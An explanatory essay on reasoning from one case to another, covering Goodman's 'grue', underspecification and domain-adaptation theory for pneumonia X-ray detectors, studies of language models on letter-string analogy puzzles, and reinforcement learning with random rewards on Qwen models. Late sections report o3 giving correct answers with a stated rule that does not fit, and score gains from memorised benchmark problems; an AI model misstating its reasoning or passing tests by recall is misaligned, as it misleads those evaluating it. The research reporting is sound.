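In Zech's pooled data, the hospital marker improved accuracy, so anyone who knew about it could see its effect in the source data. Some rules are harder to catch. Nelson Goodman, who also came up with the bags of marbles, invented the word "grue" to describe the problem. An object is grue if somebody observes it before a fixed future date t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.

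Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Examining another thousand green emeralds before t would not change that. But emeralds first examined after t will be green if the first generalisation is true and blue if the second is.

Suppose one rule, h₁, scores each X-ray for pneumonia based on the lungs. A second rule, h₂, gives the same score if the X-ray comes from NIH or Mount Sinai, and reverses it if the X-ray comes from anywhere else. The two rules agree on every source X-ray, so they make the same errors on any set of source X-rays, including one the developers kept for testing. A developer who chooses rules only by their source errors has no reason to prefer h₁.

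Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, and the same argument applies to rejecting h₂ because it mentions particular hospitals. He defined "bleen" as blue if observed before t and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if observed before t and otherwise bleen. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions, such as "green".

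This doesn't help much with a neural network, which works with pixels rather than words. A radiologist has good reasons to rely on shadows on the lung instead of metal tokens, but a training algorithm processes both as patterns of pixels, and the token is probably the simpler pattern.

### Fifty networks and one difference

Ordinary training can produce rules that agree in the source and differ elsewhere, although nobody would deliberately build the network that reverses its scores in other hospitals. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) reported this finding in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different rules that do about equally well on source data kept for testing.

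In one of their experiments, they trained the same network 50 times to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each run used the same data and settings but a different random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs and on heavily pixelated copies.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
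|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Accuracy unsurprisingly fell, but the important result is in the last column, where the networks differ 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A buyer could not have picked the better networks in advance, because scores on ordinary photographs showed no clear relation to scores on pixelated ones.

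D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with medical images. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The networks differed more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

Underspecification differs from the problem with Zech's pooled data. In that case, the best rule for the source data relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, so retraining the network would probably produce the same fault. With underspecification, the good rule may be just as accurate on the source data as the bad one, and the random seed determines which one the developer gets. She can therefore insist on the good rule without losing accuracy on the source data, but she needs something other than that accuracy to identify it.

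D'Amour and colleagues also show this with a standard model of epidemics, in which the cause is easy to see. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the number of days for which she stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. If nobody intervenes, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

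1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

Here are two diseases with invented values:

| | β | D | Early growth rate | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disease | 0.3 per day | 10 days | 0.2 per day | 30% |
| Second disease | 1.2 per day | 1 day | 0.2 per day | 1.5% |

A forecaster would learn which disease she is facing from a study of how long patients stay infectious, but not from better counts of the early cases. Epidemiologists do use such outside information.

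### A bound on the error in the target

If source data can't settle how a rule will do elsewhere, perhaps a measurement of the difference between source and target can at least limit the damage. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit of this kind. For every rule in the class that a learner can choose from,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

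The quantity d measures the distance between source inputs and target inputs. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of rules. An engineer can estimate d without labels, because she can see whether two rules disagree without knowing which is right. The other term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any rule in the class achieves.

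The proof uses the rule with the smallest sum, h\*. In the target, a rule h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree at most ½d more often in the target than in the source. In the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

In the packing house example, the sorter detects only colour, so it has four possible rules: red is ripe and green unripe, the reverse, everything is ripe, or nothing is. For orchard B, the largest gap comes from two rules that disagree only about red apples, which make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so ½d is 60 points. The fitted rule also has the smallest sum of errors, 10 + 25 = 35. Orchard C has the same mix of colours as orchard A, so d is zero. The best single rule for A and C is to call everything ripe, which has errors of 18 at A and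 6 at C.

| Errors per 100 apples | Orchard B | Orchard C |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 10 | 10 |
| ½d | 60 | 0 |
| λ | 35 | 24 |
| Upper limit on target error | 105 | 34 |
| Actual target error | 25 | 22 |

For orchard B, the bound guarantees at most 105 errors in 100 apples, which tells the manager nothing because there can't be more than 100. The bound is more informative for orchard C, but λ accounts for everything that has gone wrong there.

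Unlabelled data can't help her estimate λ, because λ includes a target error, and measuring an error requires labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule does well in both places. They think this is reasonable for a spam filter that moves to a new user, because people mostly agree on what spam is. If a radiologist can read X-rays well at both hospitals, that is some evidence that λ is small. But the network is limited to its own class of rules, and its input is an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. If the hospitals also apply different standards for what counts as pneumonia, no rule can match both sets of labels perfectly.

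The distance term is also a problem. You can estimate it by training a network to tell source inputs from target inputs; the fewer mistakes the network makes, the larger the distance. Zech's network misidentified the hospital for fewer than one in a thousand images from NIH and Mount Sinai. If the class includes a rule that good, ½d is at least 0.999, and the bound would hold even if the pneumonia network were wrong about nearly every patient. In fact, its AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695. The bound is so loose because d counts every difference on which two rules could disagree, including many that have nothing to do with pneumonia.

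### What unlabelled cases cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined whether any method could do without some of these conditions when the learner has labelled cases from the source and only unlabelled ones from the target. They considered three assumptions: the shift is a covariate shift, d is small, and λ is small. Learning succeeds if d and λ are both small, but covariate shift together with only one of the other two is not enough, whatever method the learner uses.

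This may seem odd, because covariate shift is the assumption that let the packing house manager correct her estimate for orchard B. A simplified version of one of their examples shows why it happens. The points on a line are numbered from 1 to 2,000. The source cases, all healthy, lie on the odd numbers, and the unlabeled target cases lie on the even numbers. If each rule is a cut-off on the line, two rules disagree on the stretch between their cut-offs. In any stretch, the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one, so the distance is tiny.

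In one possible world, all the target cases are healthy, and in another, they are all sick. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift because source and target share no points, so no point changes its label. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same rule. That rule gets wrong in one world every target case it gets right in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one world.

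As with Goodman's emeralds, two labellings agree on everything observed. The worlds differ only in λ, which is zero if the target cases are healthy and about 1 if they are sick. Orchard B did not have this problem because both colours of apple had already appeared in large numbers at orchard A.

Ben-David and colleagues also examined reweighting, the idea behind the transport formula. They describe two tasks with the same source data and unlabelled target data. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero in one task, but raises it from zero to 100% in the other, where the labels also change.

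These are worst cases, and they don't show that a pneumonia detector will fail in Indiana. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that people, animals and machines clearly do adapt to new conditions. The theorems rule out a guarantee from the data alone, so getting one also requires knowing how the two hospitals are related.

### Training on more hospitals

Training on X-rays from many places may help a detector work at new hospitals. Zech's pooled network scored higher in Indiana than either network trained at one hospital, though the intervals are too wide to be sure that pooling was the reason. Pooling also created the shortcut, which developers can avoid by balancing the hospitals' pneumonia rates. In the engineered sets, balancing lowered the source AUC but made it a much better predictor of the score in Indiana.

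Newer networks still have this problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares several network designs by training them on one public collection of X-rays and testing them on others. All did well on the collection they were trained on and consistently poorly on the rest. The drop in performance depended more on which two collections were involved than on which network was used, so a hospital can't solve the problem by choosing a better type of network.

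The networks usually still flagged most of the sick patients in a new collection, but they also flagged many more healthy ones. Their AUC fell less than measures that depend on a cut-off or on how common the disease is. This suggests that some of the lost performance is fairly easy to recover, because a hospital can choose a new cut-off if the network still ranks patients in roughly the right order.

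Training on more patients seems to help. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits real X-rays to add one disease at a time, so that developers can train a network on images in which only the disease has changed. Training this way largely removed shortcuts on the edited images and generally improved accuracy over training on the real NIH images alone. But on two outside collections, networks trained on much larger sets of patients did better. The edits also introduced a new shortcut. Because each edit added only one finding, the network tended to miss a disease when another was present.

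*Foundation models*, which learn from very large data collections before being adapted to a task, might do better still. *From Adults to Children* (2026) compares six of them with two conventional networks as they move from adult X-rays to children's, and says their behaviour under this shift is still poorly understood. Some medical models learn from X-rays together with radiologists' reports. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) warns that this could make shortcuts worse, because a hospital's images and reports may reflect the same local habits. It therefore measures both a model's usefulness and how much the model reveals about where its data came from.

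Pooling also has some statistical support. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, note that sites often still differ after researchers adjust for everything they recorded. Several earlier analyses found that the leftover differences have no consistent direction, so Jin and Rothenhäusler treat them as random and reduce them by pooling. On three multi-site datasets, their methods had smaller errors than reweighting alone. However, they estimated average outcomes rather than classifying images, and the difference between Mount Sinai and NIH was hardly random, because many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to go to the radiology department for a standard X-ray.

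### Removing the marker, or keeping it

Another approach, used by *invariance methods*, is to train a network so that its internal summary of an image no longer reveals the hospital. The network then can't use the patient's location as evidence.

Invariance methods work only if the information they remove is irrelevant. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) compared two situations in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*. Invariance methods are the better choice when a feature such as a patient's weight is merely correlated with the disease, but if the feature helps cause the disease, developers should give it to the network as an input.

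In one of their simulations, a high test reading is a sign of disease in patients without the feature, while a low reading is a sign of disease in patients with it. They trained predictors on a population in which 40% had the feature. A predictor using only the reading did worse than chance once that share rose above 80%. A predictor using both the reading and the feature performed no worse after the shift. An invariance method was generally not robust to the shift either.

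The hospitals in Zech's study differ in both kinds of feature. A metal token has no effect on the lungs, so a developer would want to remove it. But Mount Sinai's patients were also 16 years older on average than NIH's, and age probably affects the risk of pneumonia. A method that removes all information about the hospital may also remove information about age. The invariance method that Blaas and colleagues tested also assumes that the disease is equally common everywhere, but Mount Sinai's rate was nearly 30 times NIH's.

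Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, worked out when a network could classify even a single image unlike anything in its training data. They assume that the change does not affect the label. If the change affects only a small part of the image, it can be of any size, just as a cow is still recognisable on the Moon. If it affects every pixel, as a new camera angle does, it must be moderate, and the classes must be easy to tell apart. The token is a change of the first kind. But the hospital can be identified from most regions of an NIH image, so a move between hospitals looks more like a new camera angle, and pneumonia can be hard to tell from other things that cast a shadow on a lung.

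All of these methods need someone to say which features matter to the disease. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) calculate the smallest shift in a given variable that would reverse a statistical finding. This can help an analyst decide which variables to check first at a new site, if she has recorded them.

### Testing at the new hospital

The most direct solution is for radiologists at the new hospital to label some of its X-rays and test the network on them. This gives information about λ that unlabelled data can't provide, and it doesn't require anyone to know how the hospitals differ. D'Amour and colleagues recommend this kind of testing, in conditions that match those where a model will be used.

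It also resembles the extrapolator's circle, but a hospital with its own labelled X-rays may still need evidence from elsewhere, because checking a network takes far fewer labels than training one. Ben-David and colleagues also showed that a few target labels can be combined with many source labels. When they trained a program to judge whether reviews were favourable, a suitable mixture did better than either set alone.

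The number of X-rays needed to test the network at a hospital depends on how rare the disease is. Indiana's 39 cases gave the pooled network an interval from 0.745 to 0.885, which is too wide to tell a mediocre network from a fairly good one. To halve that width, the hospital would need about four times as many cases. If 1% of X-rays showed the disease, radiologists would have to read some 15,000 to find that many. The result would apply to the scanners and patients the hospital had at the time, so a new machine in the emergency department would be a reason to test again.

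## Language models solving letter puzzles in a changed alphabet

When a hospital adopts a pneumonia detector, people use its accuracy elsewhere to predict its accuracy there. Researchers have also tested whether a learned system can itself reason from one case. They often use letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple way to study how people make analogies. In a typical puzzle, abcd becomes abce, and the solver must work out what ijkl becomes.

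Most people answer ijkm. The change from abcd to abce is the source case, ijkl is the target, and the solver projects the way the source changed. But several rules fit the source equally well:

| Rule that fits the source | ijkl becomes | ijklmnop becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet | ijkm | ijklmnoq |
| Replace the fourth letter with the next one in the alphabet | ijkm | ijkmmnop |
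| Replace the last letter with e | ijke | ijklmnoe |
| Replace every d with e | ijkl | ijklmnop |

The solver must therefore supply a similarity rule. The l in ijkl might correspond to the d in abcd because both come last or because both come fourth, or it might not correspond at all because the letters differ. The example can't determine which rule is right, just as observations of green emeralds could not rule out "grue".

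These letter puzzles have no single correct answer, as Lewis and Mitchell (2024) point out in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, but researchers need one to score responses. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who began the debate about these puzzles and language models, used their own intuitions about which answer displays abstract reasoning, and Lewis and Mitchell adopted the same standard.

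### GPT-3 and the undergraduates

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict how a text continues. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically on letter puzzles, but Webb, Holyoak and Lu found in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that it did better on them overall than 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles.

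Webb and his colleagues used six kinds of change in their puzzles, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated one or sorting letters into order. In harder puzzles, the target also looked different from the source. The solver might have to take a change made to abcd and apply it to 1 2 3 4, or take one made to abc and apply it to the words "cold cool warm". The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning that nobody had trained it to do so.

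Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on resemblance to its training text, which contains the ordinary alphabet many times over. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues had proposed testing for this by keeping the reasoning the same but changing an assumption that nearly always holds in the training text. Across 11 tasks, models solved some of the altered versions but did worse than on the standard ones.

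In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West tested GPT-3 on letter puzzles. When they used a shuffled alphabet and larger gaps between letters, GPT-3 did much worse, while people still did well. GPT-3 kept doing well on only one kind of puzzle, removing a repeated letter, which doesn't require knowing the order of the alphabet.

### A puzzle in a shuffled alphabet

Here is the alphabet that Hodel and West used:

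| Positions | Letters in order |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | x y l k w |
| 6 to 10 | b f z t n |
| 11 to 15 | j r q a h |
| 16 to 20 | v g m u o |
| 21 to 26 | p d i c s e |

If b f z t becomes b f z n, what does p d i c become?

In this alphabet n comes right after t, so the example replaces the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, which gives p d i s. Someone who prefers the rule "replace the last letter with n" would answer p d i n. Someone who uses the ordinary alphabet will find that n comes six places before t but get stuck, because no letter comes six places before c.

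This is a concept shift because the same letter now has a different successor. But unlike the packing house manager at orchard C, the solver can see exactly what has changed, since the puzzle includes the new alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and two more that used symbols instead of letters. They gave 136 people 14 puzzles each and tested three OpenAI models on the same kinds of puzzle. People did about equally well however many letters had moved. The models did worse with the shuffled alphabets and worse still with symbols.

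Lewis and Mitchell added the harder puzzles in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a larger study with 263 people. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the expected one, averaged over the alphabets.

| | Simple target | One extra difference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
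| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

People had a large advantage only on the simplest puzzles. One extra difference, such as a longer target or a reversed one, cut their score by more than half. (GPT-3's 33.3 looks close to the human score, but it leaves out the symbol alphabets, which people found hard at that level.)

Lewis and Mitchell also examined samples of wrong answers to the simple puzzles. About 39% of people's errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models more often applied a rule that the example contradicted, and sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the puzzle.

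### Reasoning or counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025). They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out where letters fall in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to count badly. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart.

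They then let GPT-4 write and run short programs. For the puzzle above, such a program replaces each letter with its position:

6 7 8 9 becomes 6 7 8 10, so 21 22 23 24 becomes 21 22 23 25

In the changed alphabet, the 25th letter is s. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could use code. Without code, it solved 21.7% of the puzzles, and the version that could use code solved 22.5% when the researchers told it not to. Letting GPT-4 write out its working without code helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people.

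Webb, Holyoak and Lu's preprint (2024) of the same paper describes ten puzzles in which the source grew by a letter two places further on. GPT-4 got nine of them wrong, each time assuming a gap of one place without running code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the gap and answered correctly.

GPT-4 with code still made 50 errors in 120 puzzles, but 23 of those followed another rule that fitted the example. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver must change h r q a j in the same way. The researchers' rule was to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Accepting every answer that followed from a fitting rule would have raised GPT-4's score from 58% to 78%, and would have raised the human scores too.

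Lewis and Mitchell rejected the claim that the puzzles require counting, since a person can see that n follows t without knowing that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 also seemed to understand the new alphabets, because it nearly always answered correctly when they asked which letter came next. They added that code had helped less with sorting and with repairing a broken sequence, and that Webb's group had not tried code on symbols.

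GPT-4 could usually name the letter after t, but it could rarely say how far n was from t. These results can both hold if they concern different steps of the argument. A solver has to compare t with n to find the rule in the source, then name the letter after c to apply the rule to the target. GPT-4 may have failed mainly at the first step. If so, Lewis and Mitchell are right that people can solve the puzzles without counting, and Webb's group is right that GPT-4's scores understated its ability to reason by analogy. This explanation is tentative because the two groups used different alphabets and instructions.

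One could also object that the code removed the new conditions instead of coping with them, since it turned every puzzle into one about ordinary numbers. Webb and colleagues accept that description, but reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 wrote the translation without anyone suggesting it. That seems a good reply, because a system that can turn a new case into a familiar one has a real way of dealing with changed conditions, provided that the translation preserves what matters.

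### Changes that involve no counting

Counting can't explain all of the failures. Webb's group had also tested GPT-3 on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with one entry missing. If the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 with a gap, the missing number is 6. Webb's group always put the gap at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions, and in a separate test they replaced the digits with symbols.

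| Percentage correct | Original | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

GPT-4 could find the gap, since it gave the right position in all nine grids used to check this. Moving the gap may have mattered because a gap at the bottom right comes at the end of the prompt, where a language model can fill it by just continuing the text.

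Replacing every digit in these matrices lowered GPT-4's score by about 2 points, while moving one gap lowered it by 33. Someone who counted similarities would have predicted a larger drop from replacing the digits, which seems a much bigger change. People's scores would not have revealed the problem either, because the position of the gap did not matter for them.

The order of the answers could matter too. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 and people which of two stories was more like a third in its pattern of causes. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the better match came first, but 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. The size of this effect is uncertain because the test used only 18 stories.

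### Children and a list of symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave simpler letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four language models from 2024. Everyone worked on the same five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of keyboard symbols. The models also worked on many slightly shifted versions of each puzzle.

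| Percentage correct | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |

In the ordinary alphabet, GPT-4o did almost as well as the adults and much better than the children. With symbols, it did considerably worse than the children, which a researcher who had tested only the ordinary alphabet might not have expected. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a smaller version of Llama similarly became less accurate as the alphabet departed further from the normal order.

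Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly for letters one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did about equally well at this in all three alphabets, although its puzzle scores fell. So trouble finding neighbouring letters probably doesn't explain its whole decline.

The models also used literal rules that people avoided. If ab becomes acc, most people turn gh into gii, but a literal solver answers gcc. Depending on the model, 5% to 21% of answers were literal in this way, compared with virtually none of the adults' or children's. The example supports both answers, so the difference comes from how people and models approach the puzzle.

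### Newer models

These scores are now dated, and the researchers gave the models little chance to work through the puzzles. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple instructions and left out *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer.

Small models have trouble with some letter puzzles even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests two small models. Given two worked examples, both could usually replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but replacing the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet was harder. On that puzzle, Gemma produced the right new letter only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

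Reasoning models have done much better on another kind of puzzle that gives only a few examples. In ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and must make the same change to a new grid. Beger, Fu and colleagues note in *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities* that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was more accurate than people on this test. Stevenson and colleagues had asked whether generalising to unfamiliar domains is what separates human intelligence from artificial general intelligence. The o3 result is evidence against a simple yes, though a high score alone doesn't show which rules a model used.

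A model that beats people on these grids may well handle a shuffled alphabet too, since both tests require working out a rule from very little evidence. But this is itself an extrapolation from one test to another, and the digit matrices show that a small change of format can matter a lot. *ARCANA* (2026), a new test inspired by a later version of ARC-AGI, focuses on analogies between things that look very different, and it still found a substantial gap between people and the models tested.

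### Choosing the rule that people choose

A model can give a correct answer without finding the intended rule. Beger and colleagues gave o3 simple grid puzzles, each about a single concept, and examined both its answers and the rules it stated. In a puzzle about top and bottom, o3 produced the correct grid but stated a rule that had nothing to do with top and bottom and failed on two of the puzzle's examples.

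When a model states the intended rule and applies it in many alphabets, this is good evidence that it generalises from one example much as people do, but not that the example justifies the rule. A second example, in which mnop becomes mnoq, would rule out "replace the last letter with e", but it would not show whether the rule changes the last letter or the fourth.

People do have a reason to prefer ijkm. Puzzle-setters usually have a relation such as "next in the alphabet" in mind, and anyone who has seen other puzzles has evidence of this. That knowledge can supply the missing determination rule for puzzles, but not for every string of letters.

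Suppose an office worker sees that a colleague has changed the file code abcd to abce, and she has to update ijkl in the same way. The new code is ijkm if the last letter counts revisions, but ijke if e marks a file as expired. A language model that answers ijkm makes the choice most people would, but the right answer depends on how the office labels its files.

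## A training method that worked on one family of models

Researchers who develop training methods for language models also reason from one case. In early 2025, many of them tested their methods on Qwen2.5-Math, a family of math models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and drew conclusions about language models in general. Qwen was a sensible choice because it reasons well and anyone can download it. The source case was Qwen2.5-Math, the target was any other language model, and the projected property was the improvement from a training method.

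The method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model writes several answers to a mathematics problem. A checker, usually a simple program, gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't, so nobody has to write out a worked solution. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

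### One problem about a sail

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (April 2025) asked how few problems this training needs. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one geometry problem from a set of 1,209. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on all 1,209 problems also gave 73.6%.

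A problem about a sail worked about as well. The wind's pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind's speed, and a wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet. The task is to find the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, although the data set gave it as 12.8. The model had little to learn from this problem, since 57.8% of its answers before training were already 12.7. Within 100 steps it nearly always gave the answer that earned the reward, but its test scores kept rising for more than another thousand steps.

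Wang and colleagues also tried other models. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| | Before | After one problem | After 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Llama is a family of models from the American company Meta. Wang and colleagues describe the improvements across models as similar and substantial, which seems to overstate the result in the last row. Training on one problem worked nearly as well as training on 1,209 for Llama too, but only because neither helped much.

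There was also a warning in the results for Qwen itself. Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the sail problem with different answers marked as correct:

| Answer that earned the reward | Best MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|
| 12.8 | 74.8% |
| 12.7 | 73.4% |
| 4 | 57.0% |
| 929725 | 64.4% |

The model had almost no chance of answering 929725, so it received practically no rewards in that run, yet it still improved by 28 points. It reached 63.4% when the researchers removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied answers. So about 70% of the improvement did not require telling the model which answers were right. Some of that improvement came from fixing the format, because the untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless phrase and never gave a final answer.

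### Rewards from a coin toss

In their own blog post, Shao and colleagues explain that results like these made them wonder where the useful signal was coming from. Two of Wang's team joined them. For Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, the next step was to make the rewards worse on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with several kinds of reward:

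| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss brought almost three quarters of the gain from correct marking.

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models with the same rewards. Two were general-purpose Qwen models, which also improved when wrong answers were rewarded. The other six were Llama models and OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI develops with public training data. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers barely helped these six, and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only when correct answers were rewarded. The researchers also repeated the training on a single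 problem, which worked on Qwen but often didn't improve models from the other families.

The projection therefore failed for most of these rewards. Correct marking did help OLMo too, but researchers who had tested only Qwen could not have known which of their methods would carry over.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues read Qwen's answers to find out what was special about it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and generated the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) During training with wrong or random rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

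They tested whether the code was responsible by making each model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python." The effect on MATH-500 depended on the model:

| | Usual score | Score when starting with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

So writing code helps Qwen2.5-Math and hurts the other models. Anything that makes Qwen2.5-Math write code more often will raise its score, even if the model learns no mathematics.

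Rewards assigned by coin toss should push every answer up as often as down, but Shao and colleagues suggest they can strengthen a habit because of *clipping*, a limit on how much the training algorithm can change the model in one round. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% in a round, the algorithm ignores pushes that would raise it further but accepts pushes that lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the algorithm does the opposite. A token that starts at 0.9 can fall past its lower limit of 0.72, but it can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore only blocks pushes that would lower such a token further, and over many rounds the model's strongest habits get stronger. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, though some runs improved by chance.

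Code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from every answer that contained Python, rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Llama, which almost never writes code, also benefits from such rewards on two kinds of reasoning task.

Some of the gain may not have been an improvement in mathematics. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. The score before training therefore depended partly on how the researchers had asked the questions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu sensibly argue that a training method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting alone.

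### Problems that Qwen had seen before

In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Reasoning or Reciting?*) proposed a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* Alibaba trained Qwen on enormous amounts of internet text, including websites where people post benchmark problems with their solutions. Perhaps Qwen had memorised the solutions, and the later training only helped it recall them.

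They checked by giving models the beginning of a problem. One MATH-500 problem starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and then correctly answered 7. Llama made up a different problem. The next table shows the results when the models were given the first 60% of each problem.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
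| MATH-500: reproduced the rest exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the right answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: reproduced the rest exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench: gave the right answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench is a test released too late to be in Qwen's training data. Its bottom two rows make it hard to argue that Qwen is simply good at guessing how problems end.

Results from Shao and colleagues fit this explanation. On the 2024 papers of AIME, an American competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 papers, written after Alibaba collected its data, rewards other than correct marking changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so these figures are rough.

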